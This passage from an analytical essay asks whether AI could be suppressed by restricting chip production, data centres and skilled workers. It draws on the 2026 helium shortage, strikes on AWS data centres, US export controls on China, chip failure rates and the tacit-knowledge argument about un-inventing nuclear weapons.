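Recycling made those stocks last longer. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses at its leading fabs. At 85%, a fab buys only 15 units of new helium for every 100 it uses. If it lost 88% of those purchases, to match Taiwan's dependence on Qatar, it would be short about 13 units per 100. A stock equal to two months of total use would cover that gap for about fifteen months. TSMC's "two months" may refer to purchases instead, in which case the stock would run out much sooner.

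Other suppliers then replaced much of the helium Qatar had sold to chipmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix accepted higher prices and signed more long-term contracts with Linde and Air Products, gas companies that get most of their helium from the United States. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each getting more of their noble gases, including helium, from the US than from any other country (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Chipmakers could easily afford to outbid other buyers because helium accounts for less than 1% of the cost of making a wafer. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected the disruption to take only about half a percentage point off its profit margin each quarter.

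In November, about 30% of the world's helium supply was still cut off, and one of the three suppliers of Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, was limiting how much the company could buy, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). A chemist interviewed for the article had not heard of any plants closing. Without new deliveries, stocks of two to four months would probably have run low by summer, so by autumn the industry must have been relying mainly on recycling and other suppliers.

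Some governments made the shortage worse by restricting helium exports. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). China temporarily banned exports on 10 July, according to Hsiao (2026) in *China's temporary helium export ban*. The US, which had sold off its own helium reserve in 2024, responded in October by adding helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers.

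East Asian chipmakers used to rely on Qatar, which had no wish to restrict AI. They now rely much more on the United States, which already restricts chip exports. This shift helped the industry survive the accident, but it also gave the US government more power over the industry.

### Earlier shocks

Chipmakers had coped with similar problems before. In 2022 Russia's invasion of Ukraine stopped production at two companies that made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which is needed for the lasers in older lithography machines. Prices soared, but chipmakers used their stocks, recycled more and bought from other countries. In September 2024 a hurricane flooded Spruce Pine in North Carolina, the source of most of the very pure quartz used to grow silicon crystals. The larger of the two mining companies there resumed production within about two weeks, and the flood barely affected the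 chip industry.

One of the two more damaging cases in *Slowing Moore's Law* was a July 1993 explosion at a Japanese chemical plant, which cut off at least 60% of the supply of a resin used in packaging memory chips. Manufacturers found substitutes within a week, but speculators had already started buying up chips, and one dealer said the open-market price had risen from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks. An actual chip shortage lasted until the end of 1995, although one analyst blamed it mostly on other causes.

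Thailand had about a quarter of the world's capacity for making hard drives when floods hit the centre of its industry in October 2011. Shipments took almost a year to recover. The storage company Backblaze didn't get back to its pre-flood cost per gigabyte until September 2013, and prices fell more slowly afterwards than they had before the floods. Gwern estimates that the floods set progress back by about two years. That may overstate their effect, because hard-drive makers were also merging at the time, which eventually left only three.

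The floods did more lasting harm than the loss of helium, probably because they hit the factories themselves. Helium from Wyoming works as well as helium from Qatar, and other buyers can do without it. A flooded factory full of specialised machines takes much longer to replace. None of the shocks in 2022, 2024 or 2026 closed TSMC's leading fabs, ASML or the plants that make high-bandwidth memory. These shocks are good evidence that the industry can cope with losing a raw material, but its most concentrated steps remain largely untested.

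### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In early March 2026 Iranian strikes hit three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that these were believed to be the first air strikes to deliberately target data centres. The strikes disrupted banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region.

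Cloud companies group their data centres into regions and divide each region into zones, so that if a fire or power cut disables one zone, the others can take over. But the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region at once, and customers who had relied on the zones to back each other up lost service, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026).

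AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other parts of the world. After more strikes in March and April, it said that repairs in the UAE would take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. That estimate proved too optimistic. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS announced it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. AWS was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised an update in the coming months.

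The buildings were out of action for more than half a year, but AWS said that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions. The loss was small for the company as a whole, and it was planning to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

Some customers could not move to data centres abroad because government agencies, banks and healthcare providers in the region are often legally required to keep their data inside the country. Christian writes that they had to put up with the outage while everyone else could use working data centres abroad.

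As far as anyone has reported, the strikes hit ordinary cloud data centres, not sites for training frontier models. A bank's software can run almost anywhere, but a training run that needs 100,000 connected chips is harder to move because few other sites are big enough and their owners are already using them. The strikes therefore show that people can quickly replace the loss of a small share of the world's computing capacity, but they show little about what would happen if the biggest AI data centres closed.

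### Why accidents are weak evidence about suppression

The supply chain's resilience in 2026 doesn't show that it could withstand an attempt to suppress AI, because after an accident almost everyone wants supply to recover. Gas companies wanted to sell more helium, chipmakers wanted to buy it, and the governments of South Korea, Japan and the United States wanted to help. If governments were trying to suppress AI, they would be working to prevent the recovery.

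Each of the things that protected chip output would work differently in that case:

- Stockpiles help because they keep a fab running until new supplies arrive. If governments made sure that no new supplies arrived, a stockpile would only postpone the closure.
- Recycling reduces how much helium a fab has to buy. It is no use to a fab that the government has ordered to close.
- Other suppliers stepped in because it was legal and profitable. A government that wanted to stop chipmaking could forbid them to.
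- High prices drew helium towards chipmakers. Under a ban, high prices would attract smugglers instead, and smugglers can hide a box of chips far more easily than a fab.

A government with authority over a fab can also shut it down by withdrawing its licence to operate, even if the fab has all the helium it needs. Suppression therefore wouldn't need to rely on a shortage of raw materials, which was the concern in the helium crisis.

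The industry's resilience matters if suppression is only partial. If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands closed their fabs but China refused, China would be in roughly the position that chipmakers were in after Ras Laffan, with strong reasons to find substitutes and a government helping it do so. Its job would be much harder, because it would have to replace EUV machines instead of a gas. But how quickly the industry reorganised in 2026 is a reason to expect that any major country left outside an agreement would make a serious attempt to replace what it had lost.

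The Russian and Chinese restrictions on helium are a minor example of governments deliberately withholding supplies. Wafer shipments still grew, but both governments were trying to protect their own industries, not to stop anyone from making chips, and the world's largest helium producer kept selling.

### Export controls on China

The longest attempt to deny anyone AI hardware is the American one against China. In October 2022 the US began requiring licences to sell China the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories. Japan and the Netherlands added restrictions on equipment in 2023.

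The controls have had many gaps, some of which the US created itself. After the first rules, Nvidia designed slower chips that it could still legally sell in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 of them. The US banned those chips in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another to fit the new limits. The US stopped sales of that chip in April 2025, then allowed them again within months. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Smugglers have also supplied some chips to China.

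Even so, the controls seem to have slowed China's progress in hardware considerably. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, while SMIC, still without EUV machines, was several years behind. Feith's estimate that Huawei's output would be 1–2% of the American total in 2026 suggests that the gap in quantity is even bigger than the gap in quality. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the controls, because Chinese chipmakers were already behind in 2022. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

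China has replaced some of what it lost. Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese developers can use in place of Nvidia's, and SMIC makes them. Chinese firms are also developing their own high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. China has made the most progress in design, where a new competitor needs skilled engineers and a few years, and the least in EUV, as one would expect from the map of suppliers.

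The delay has been much smaller for AI models than for chips, with the best Chinese models only some months behind. Chinese developers have kept up partly by using their chips efficiently and renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A Chinese company could legally train a model in a data centre in Southeast Asia without importing any chips.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese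 AI model development* (2026).

This is only a forecast, and it describes the worst case for Moonshot, but it gives a rough idea of what fairly strict denial might achieve against a capable developer. Moonshot would release new models about half as often. It would keep releasing them because it would still have the chips inside China and whatever Huawei could add. Better methods would also let it do more with the same hardware over time.

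The controls on China are a misleading test of suppression. They understate what a worldwide agreement could do, because the market kept growing elsewhere and China could still rent foreign chips, buy the permitted ones and learn from research published abroad. Most of that help would have disappeared if every major country had closed its fabs and restricted its data centres. But countries also had a stronger incentive to enforce the controls than they would have to enforce a worldwide agreement. They gave up some sales, but kept the technology for themselves and held back a rival. Under a halt or suppression, they would have to give up the technology too.

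The controls also give some idea of how long denial can last. The Dutch government first blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. If China meets its target of making chips with its own machines between 2028 and 2030, denying it the hardest part of the supply chain will have worked for about a decade. China may well need longer, since ASML took eighteen years to get from a prototype to the mass market, but China already knows the technology works and can hire people who have worked on it. China started trying in earnest to build its own machines because other countries had refused to sell it theirs.

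## If chip production stopped, how long would AI last?

If every factory that makes AI chips closed permanently, AI would depend on existing chips, which would gradually break. How long it lasted would depend on how many chips there are, how quickly they fail, and how much more researchers learn to do with the ones that still work.

### How much hardware exists

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure of 17.1 million.

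Both are already out of date. Epoch AI's quarterly chip sales figures add up to 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. At the 2.6-fold annual growth mentioned earlier, the total would reach about 33 million by mid-2026 and pass 50 million by the end of that year. The calculations below use 33 million.

Electricity use provides a rough check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, while a B300 draws 1,400 watts but does about two and a half times as much work. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double the power needed, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. At those rates, 33 million H100-equivalents would need around 40 gigawatts, which fits the earlier estimate of tens of gigawatts.

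The sales figures could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they include chips that customers haven't installed yet. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. If production stopped, the amount of working hardware would keep growing for another three to six months as customers installed the chips they had already bought.

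Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A worldwide stop in production would roughly freeze those shares.

Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, the most of any model whose training compute Epoch AI knew at the time. An H100 performs perhaps 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so training Grok 4 required the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s running for a year. If all the world's AI chips, equivalent to 33 million H100s, could work together, they would finish the job in about eleven hours.

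### Broken chips and outdated chips

Estimates of how long AI chips last often don't distinguish between chips that break and chips that still work but are no longer worth the electricity to run.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that, for leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. The older chips still worked, and many stayed in wide use for other tasks. Developers moved on because each new generation does more computation per dollar and per watt. Energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year, so a company with a limited power supply can get more computation by replacing working chips.

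That reason would disappear if there were no new chips to buy. Owners would keep old ones running for as long as they could, especially since scarcity would make them more valuable. The price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, even though the total stock was growing quickly.

Physical failure is harder to measure because companies publish little about it. The lifetime of three to six years mentioned earlier is a rough figure. Epoch AI calls the exact numbers controversial and thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. It doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because new sales are so large that retirements barely affect them, but retirements would start to matter as soon as production stopped.

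One of the few detailed public records of chip failures comes from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days the company recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 220 of them to faulty chips or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would fail each year. This probably overstates permanent losses, because some faulty chips work again after a reset or repair. But Meta's chips were fairly new, and older ones may fail more often. An annual failure rate of 9% is a reasonable working assumption and 20% is a pessimistic one, but neither is a reliable measurement of how fast the world's chips would fail.

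### The decay calculation

Let S be the stock of chips when production stops, and f the fraction that fails each year. Let g be the yearly improvement in algorithms, so that g = 3 means researchers can get the same result with a third of the compute. After t years, the surviving chips can do as much as this many chips could do at the start:

S × (1 − f)ᵗ × gᵗ

| | 9% fail each year | 20% fail each year |
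|---|---|---|
| Time until half the chips are left | About 7 years | About 3 years |
| Time until 1% are left | About 49 years | About 21 years |
| Chips left after 10 years, starting from 33 million | 13 million | 3.5 million |
| Yearly algorithmic progress that cancels the losses | 10% | 25% |
| Yearly growth in what the chips can do, if g = 3 | 2.7-fold | 2.4-fold |

The decline in the top three rows is very slow, even though they leave out algorithmic progress. At a 20% failure rate, about 380,000 H100-equivalents would remain after twenty years, enough to train nine models the size of Grok 4 every year. Closing the fabs would therefore be a poor way to suppress AI.

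Stopping chip production would still slow AI progress considerably. The compute that developers use to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the combined effect is like having fifteen times as much compute each year. With no new chips, the yearly increase would be 2.4- to 2.7-fold. If every tenfold increase improves models by about the same amount, they would improve roughly a third as fast as before.

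These results depend on shaky assumptions, including a constant failure rate, which implies that a few chips survive almost indefinitely. Real hardware also wears out. If every chip died at six years old, the whole stock would be gone in six years, and most of it would go in the last year, because most of the world's AI computing power is new. Owners could delay the losses by running chips cooler and less intensively, or by keeping some in storage. Nobody has run a large number of AI chips for twenty years, so the later part of the decline is guesswork.

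The formula also counts only AI chips, while a server needs power supplies, cooling pumps, network equipment and storage. Other factories could keep making these parts if governments closed only the production lines for AI chips, but closing every advanced fab would also cause shortages of network chips and memory, and operators would have to strip failed servers for spares. Nvidia's recent systems put 72 chips in one rack, so a missing part could idle many working chips.

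The most important assumption is that algorithms would keep improving without new hardware.

### How fast algorithms improve

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 after about four years at the slowest rate, or just over one year at the fastest.

The estimates differ largely because researchers have measured different things. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute language models needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell nearly threefold a year. Aaron Scher's estimate of 60 is for how much less compute a later developer needs to match what a leading model could already do. Later developers have an advantage because they know the goal is achievable, can read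 about the leader's methods, and can train on the leader's outputs.

The slower rate is a better guide to how quickly the best models would improve on a fixed stock of chips. The catch-up rate is more relevant to whether somebody with a small, hidden cluster could reproduce a dangerous model that a large company had already built. Barnett warns that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model. Going from 100,000 chips to one would take about ten years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and less than three if it improved sixtyfold. The trends probably won't hold that far, since even a very efficient model has to fit in the chip's memory and learn from a lot of data.

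Two other figures can't be used for g because they include gains from hardware. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of quality, but some of that decline comes from cheaper hardware. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from the better memory and faster connections of newer chips, and that part would disappear if production stopped.

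### Whether progress needs new chips

All of these estimates come from years when researchers' compute was growing rapidly, so we can't tell from them what would happen if it started to shrink.

There are good reasons to expect slower progress. Researchers find better methods mainly by running experiments, which use chips. They also have to test promising ideas at large scale, because some that help small models don't help big ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models and found that these accounted for only a small part of the gains between 2012 and 2023. They attributed most of the gains to changes that help more as models grow, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, past progress came partly from growing compute, and g would fall once compute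 stopped growing.

Epoch AI is more optimistic about a slowdown in compute growth. It sees no reason to expect progress to stall, because companies can still do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. But it is considering a future in which spending on chips levels off and companies keep buying better ones every year, which is much milder than a complete stop in chip production.

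If chip production stopped, leading developers would still have some room to grow, because they could try to outbid other users for existing computing power. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the AI computing power running worldwide, and OpenAI used 10–15%. The rest was used for things like choosing posts for social media feeds and running smaller companies' models. OpenAI had been increasing its compute about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would need the entire world's supply after about a year and a half. It couldn't get all of it, and its share has probably risen since the end of 2025, but a leading developer might manage another year of fairly normal growth.

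AI could also keep improving with much slower algorithmic progress. Progress of 10% a year would cancel a 9% annual chip failure rate, and 25% would cancel a 20% rate. Even the lowest estimate that Barnett cites is a threefold annual improvement, or 200%. If losing access to new chips eliminated nine-tenths of that, algorithms would still improve by 20% a year, enough to offset the lower failure rate and most of the higher one. AI therefore seems likely to keep getting better for at least several years after the last fab closed, unless governments also restricted research. A radically more efficient way of building AI, or models that could do the research themselves, would get even more out of the remaining chips.

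### Training on scattered chips

Closing or monitoring the big data centres might not stop developers from training a model if they could use many small groups of chips in different places. Training this way is difficult because the chips have to keep combining their corrections to the model's weights. Inside a data centre they do this over very fast cables, but over the internet it takes far longer, and the chips spend much of their time waiting. Developers can let each site work alone for longer, or compress what it sends, but if they go too far, the sites' versions of the model drift apart and training becomes less efficient. Each site also needs enough memory for its share of the work.

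The largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and even that run used proper AI chips. Large companies can train at a much larger scale by linking their own data centres with dedicated fibre, as Google did for its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023, but inspectors could find those data centres.

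The 0.1% figure is reassuring only for the next few years. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a training run of that size could match today's frontier models in a little over six years, even without improvements in decentralised training. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the number of chips they can contain. Governments could also ask internet providers to look for the data traffic that decentralised training produces. These measures would become more intrusive as the permitted clusters got smaller.

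Ordinary phones and computers are a much worse substitute. One frontier training run would need 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to an estimate that Astral Codex Ten cites from Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. The Chinese government could conceivably enlist that many devices, but not secretly.

This estimate will also become outdated. After five years of threefold progress, a model equal to today's best would need only 0.02–0.04% of the same devices. That is still more than a million phones and computers communicating over slow connections, but criminals have controlled networks of hacked devices that large before. The stock of consumer devices is also growing slowly, and Astral Codex Ten projects that its total computing power will double by the mid-2030s. Whether the stock kept growing after a stop would depend on which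 fabs closed. Governments that wanted phone production to continue would have to leave some advanced fabs open and make sure they didn't produce AI chips.

### Restarting and rebuilding

The decay calculation assumes that nobody starts making chips again. How quickly they could depends on what had been lost.

An idle fab with its staff still in place could restart fairly quickly. Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, shut down when a winter storm cut its power in February 2021, and took more than a month to return to nearly normal production. A fab that had stood empty for years would take much longer. A reasonable guess is one or two years, since its machines would need repairs and recalibration and many of its engineers would have found other work.

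Having only the building would save little time. Intel estimated that its Fab 42 in Arizona needed 24,000 tons of steel reinforcement and about 10.5 million hours of labour. *Slowing Moore's Law* recounts that Intel stopped work on the fab in January 2014, after about $1 billion of construction. Intel revived the project in 2017 with a plan to spend $7 billion, and the fab was running in 2020. So Intel needed more than three years even with a building, experienced staff and suppliers who were still in business, compared with the four or five years an experienced firm needs when it starts with an empty field.

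Rebuilding the EUV machines would take longest. Judging by China's attempt, a country that has to develop its own would need about a decade. A country that had ASML's drawings, a working machine to copy and some of the original engineers could presumably do it faster. If the machines and the people were both gone, rebuilding could take as long as the original development. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature.

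The existing chips would probably last through most of these delays. If 20% of them failed each year, about a third would still work five years after a stop, and at 9% a year almost two-thirds would. A country that decided to build a new fab on the day the old ones closed could have it running long before its old chips gave out. To get rid of AI by stopping production, governments would have to prevent anyone from rebuilding for decades and, in the meantime, lock up the chips that still worked.

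### The risk of a jump after a pause

A government ban on training more capable AI models might lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ended. If companies could still make chips and improve algorithms during the ban, these would pile up unused. Developers could then use them all in one enormous training run, and AI might improve more in a few months than it normally would in years. People who worry about this call the unused potential an "overhang".

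If training were banned for three years while the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, there would be about 18 times as much computing power when the ban ended. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, each chip would be 27 times more useful. Together, these gains would allow a training run equivalent to one about 475 times larger than before the ban. Developers would skip the intermediate models, which would have given them and everyone else a chance to find problems while the systems were less powerful.

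The size of the jump depends on what the governments had stopped:

| What stops for three years | Increase in what developers could train with afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training of more capable models only | About 475-fold |
| Training and chip production | 14- to 20-fold |
| Training, chip production and algorithmic research | None; a quarter to a half of the chips have failed |

Even the 475-fold jump would not take AI further than it would have gone without the ban. If training compute and algorithms had kept improving at their recent rates, the increase over the same three years would have been more than 3,000-fold. That pace could hardly have continued, because it relies on leading developers taking an ever larger share of the world's chips. If their compute had grown only as fast as the total stock, the jump would bring AI to about where it would have been anyway. The danger is that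 society would have only a few months to adjust to changes that would otherwise have taken three years. But people would also have had three extra years to prepare, which would be valuable if they used them to make AI safer.

Chips and algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a ban on training. Companies would have less reason to buy chips if they couldn't train better models, and researchers couldn't test their ideas in large training runs. But existing models would stay in use, and running them already takes more compute than training them. Demand for chips could therefore stay high, and the ban might not be enough to end the build-up of chips.

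Governments could avoid a jump in AI capabilities by lifting the ban gradually, allowing slightly larger training runs each year. Plan A describes a ceiling on capabilities that rises in this way. A gradual approach would work if the countries ended the halt by agreement. If the halt collapsed because one of them broke the rules, the others would probably rush to use everything they had. The size of the jump would then depend on how many chips and better algorithms had accumulated. This is a good reason to limit chip production during a halt, even though the existing chips would last for years.

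## How much does AI depend on human workers?

If chip production stopped, the remaining chips would be useless without people to power and repair them, as would an idle fab without people who knew how to run it. Governments could therefore try to restrain AI by restricting workers as well as hardware. The ability to build and run AI might even be lost if skilled workers retired without training successors.

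How well reversing or suppressing AI would work depends on human workers. AI needs researchers to improve its models, engineers to make its chips and the machines that print them, and technicians to keep data centres and power supplies running.

| | AI researchers | Chip and equipment engineers | Data-centre and power technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough number | Hundreds to low thousands at the frontier | Part of a chip workforce of over two million, with more than 80,000 people at TSMC and 40,000 at ASML | Over two million data-centre staff, plus millions of electricians and power workers |
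| Time to train | Often five years for a doctorate, though some leading researchers have none | A degree, then a year or more in a working fab | Months for routine work, four or five years for an electrician |
| How replaceable | Rivals catch up in months or a few years | Individuals are replaceable, but an experienced team is very hard to replace | Easy to replace one by one, but needed every day |

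The chipmaking total comes from the consultancy Deloitte, and the data-centre total comes from the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators. Both estimates date from the early 2020s, and the current numbers are probably higher.

Technicians are the easiest of these workers to replace, but their absence would disrupt AI soonest. Data centres would probably start to fail within days or weeks if every technician stopped work, whereas people could go on using today's models for years if every AI researcher did.

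### How many people can advance the frontier?

The low estimate for researchers comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who based it on the number of researchers and engineers at top AI companies. It therefore counts people who can do the work now and leaves out other software engineers who might learn. If there are 20 million software engineers in the world and only one in a thousand could learn, that would be 20,000 people, several times the low estimate.

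The low estimate may also reflect the number of jobs more than the number of people who could do them. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025, so evidently many thousands of people can do publishable research. Most of them have never trained a frontier model because only a few companies own enough chips.

People who get the chance can learn quickly. Alec Radford had only a bachelor's degree when he led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution of more than 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers found that over half had never studied or worked outside China. They had reached or come near the frontier without first working for an American company.

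The time rivals would need to catch up is another measure of how replaceable AI researchers are. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These guesses depend on chips as well as people, but they suggest that the world could lose most of its best AI researchers and make up the lost ground within a few years.

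Having so few experts would still help inspectors. Barnett notes that a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret project without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest paying researchers to work on something else, as the US government did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. That could be cheap compared with what AI companies spend on chips, but it would work only while there were few experts, and high pay for leaving the field might attract people into it.

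### MacKenzie and Spinardi's study of nuclear weapons

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the classic argument that a technology could disappear with its workforce. It challenges the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented.

The argument relies on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can write explicit knowledge down, store it and copy it. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by practice and can't fully put into words. Most adults can ride a bicycle, for example, but couldn't explain how. A skill can die out if nobody practises it or passes it on, even if written records survive.

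MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, describes three kinds of evidence that bomb-making needs tacit knowledge. One is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists expected that producing the nuclear material would be hard but turning it into a bomb would be fairly simple. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that Eugene Wigner tried to talk Edward Teller out of joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos, since Wigner expected the work there to be too simple. In the end the laboratory employed thousands of people, and much of their effort went into engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

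The researchers also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters. Designers told them that even the best computer models were only approximations. The designers relied on judgement developed by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing how real tests turned out. They needed it even to decide whether two weapons built to the same design were really the same.

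The remaining evidence came from other countries' bomb programmes. Every later programme seems to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project, even though its team knew that a bomb was possible. US officials said that China had given Pakistan a detailed, tested design, yet Pakistan needed several years to master it. One official reportedly compared the design to a recipe, which doesn't guarantee that a beginner's first cake will turn out well. Iraq bought advanced equipment and computer programs and searched the published literature thoroughly, but it had no weapon in 1991, after about fifteen years. Its main weakness was a lack of skilled people.

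MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge might vanish. People could build the weapons again, but they would have to reinvent much of the craft instead of copying it. The researchers did not argue that such a break was likely or desirable.

A later American case fits their thesis well. The United States stopped making a classified warhead material, codenamed Fogbank, around 1989 and needed it again in the 2000s, when few records or experienced staff remained. A new plant followed the old process, but the product came out wrong. Engineers eventually discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity that modern cleaning removed. The original workers had not known the impurity was important. The skill was lost in little more than a decade, and recovering it took several years.

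### Objections to the un-invention thesis

MacKenzie acknowledges several weaknesses in the evidence. Some of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a motive to insist that computers could not replace tests. However, those who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. Iraq lost a reactor to an Israeli air raid in 1981, which set it back for reasons unrelated to skill. Most countries had to produce their own nuclear material, so the length of their programmes doesn't show how long the design alone would have taken. Three of the four countries that later moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had, which suggests that tacit knowledge matters less at some stages than others.

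A more basic objection is that nobody can erase the knowledge that something is possible. Before 1945, several governments doubted that an atomic bomb was worth the cost. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union made one a top priority and tested its first bomb four years later. The Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without much personal contact with an earlier programme. So even if tacit knowledge is essential, a determined country can develop it again, and un-invention would delay the technology's return by years, or perhaps a decade or two.

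Related industries can also preserve the relevant skills. People learn to handle nuclear material in civilian nuclear power, and they learn about explosives in other military work. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex. A country would also have to dismantle the institutions, materials and networks that support the weapons, and change what people think the weapons are for.

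### Could people forget how to make AI chips?

Chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge at least as much as bomb-making does. A leading chip goes through more than a thousand manufacturing steps, and no single TSMC employee understands them all. Specialists adjust each machine to work with the ones before and after it, and the company learns from the faults in millions of finished chips. This skill is spread across the team, so a rival that hires a few good engineers may still be unable to run a fab.

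Even experts can't fully explain what makes a chip fab work. When Intel has perfected a process in one fab, it tries to duplicate everything in the next, down to the length of pipes, under a policy called "Copy Exactly!". Its engineers don't always know which details matter, so they copy all of them. A company can therefore largely reproduce its own success without fully understanding it, provided it still has a working fab to copy.

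TSMC had to move people as well as machines to Arizona. It sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan, many for a year or more, and brought experienced Taiwanese technicians to the new site. In 2023 it blamed a shortage of skilled workers for postponing production from 2024 to 2025, although it started in late 2024. Written instructions weren't enough even for the world's best chipmaker, but with experienced people to teach the newcomers, the shortage delayed production by only months.

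The same mobility helps countries get round controls on machines, because they can hire people who understand the technology. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, moved to Samsung and later to SMIC, and many observers credit him with speeding up both companies' progress. Reuters reported that former ASML engineers helped build China's prototype EUV machine.

Equipment can replace some skill. A company that buys an EUV machine doesn't need to know how to polish its mirrors, just as Iraq could buy computers instead of designing them. But the buyer still needs people who can keep the machine working and fit it into a manufacturing process, and Iraq's experience suggests that a newcomer would struggle with this.

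The industries that would remain are a bigger problem for un-invention. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI chip production but let ordinary chip production continue under monitoring. That would spare consumers, but TSMC makes phone processors with much the same equipment and staff as AI chips, so engineers who kept making phone chips would keep most of the skills needed for AI chips. To make people forget how to produce AI chips, governments would have to close every advanced fab, including the ones that supply phones and laptops.

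They would also have to keep the fabs closed for a very long time. If engineers work for forty years and are spread evenly across career stages, a quarter would have retired ten years after a complete closure, half after twenty, and all after forty. Skills would fade sooner, since an engineer who hasn't worked in a fab for fifteen years would be badly out of practice, and the Fogbank team lost something essential in little more than a decade. Even so, rebuilding would be far easier after ten years than after fifty.

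Un-inventing advanced chips is therefore conceivable, but it would require a stricter and longer closure than anyone in this debate proposes. Afterwards, people would still know from old products and textbooks that such chips were possible and which methods had worked.

### Could people forget how to build AI models?

Nobody could write down how to make a leading chip, even at great length. AI research is much harder to forget because so much of it is written down. In 2023 the researcher Andrej Karpathy published nanoGPT, which contains the essential code for a small language model in about 600 lines. With eight AI chips and about four days, anyone could use it to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

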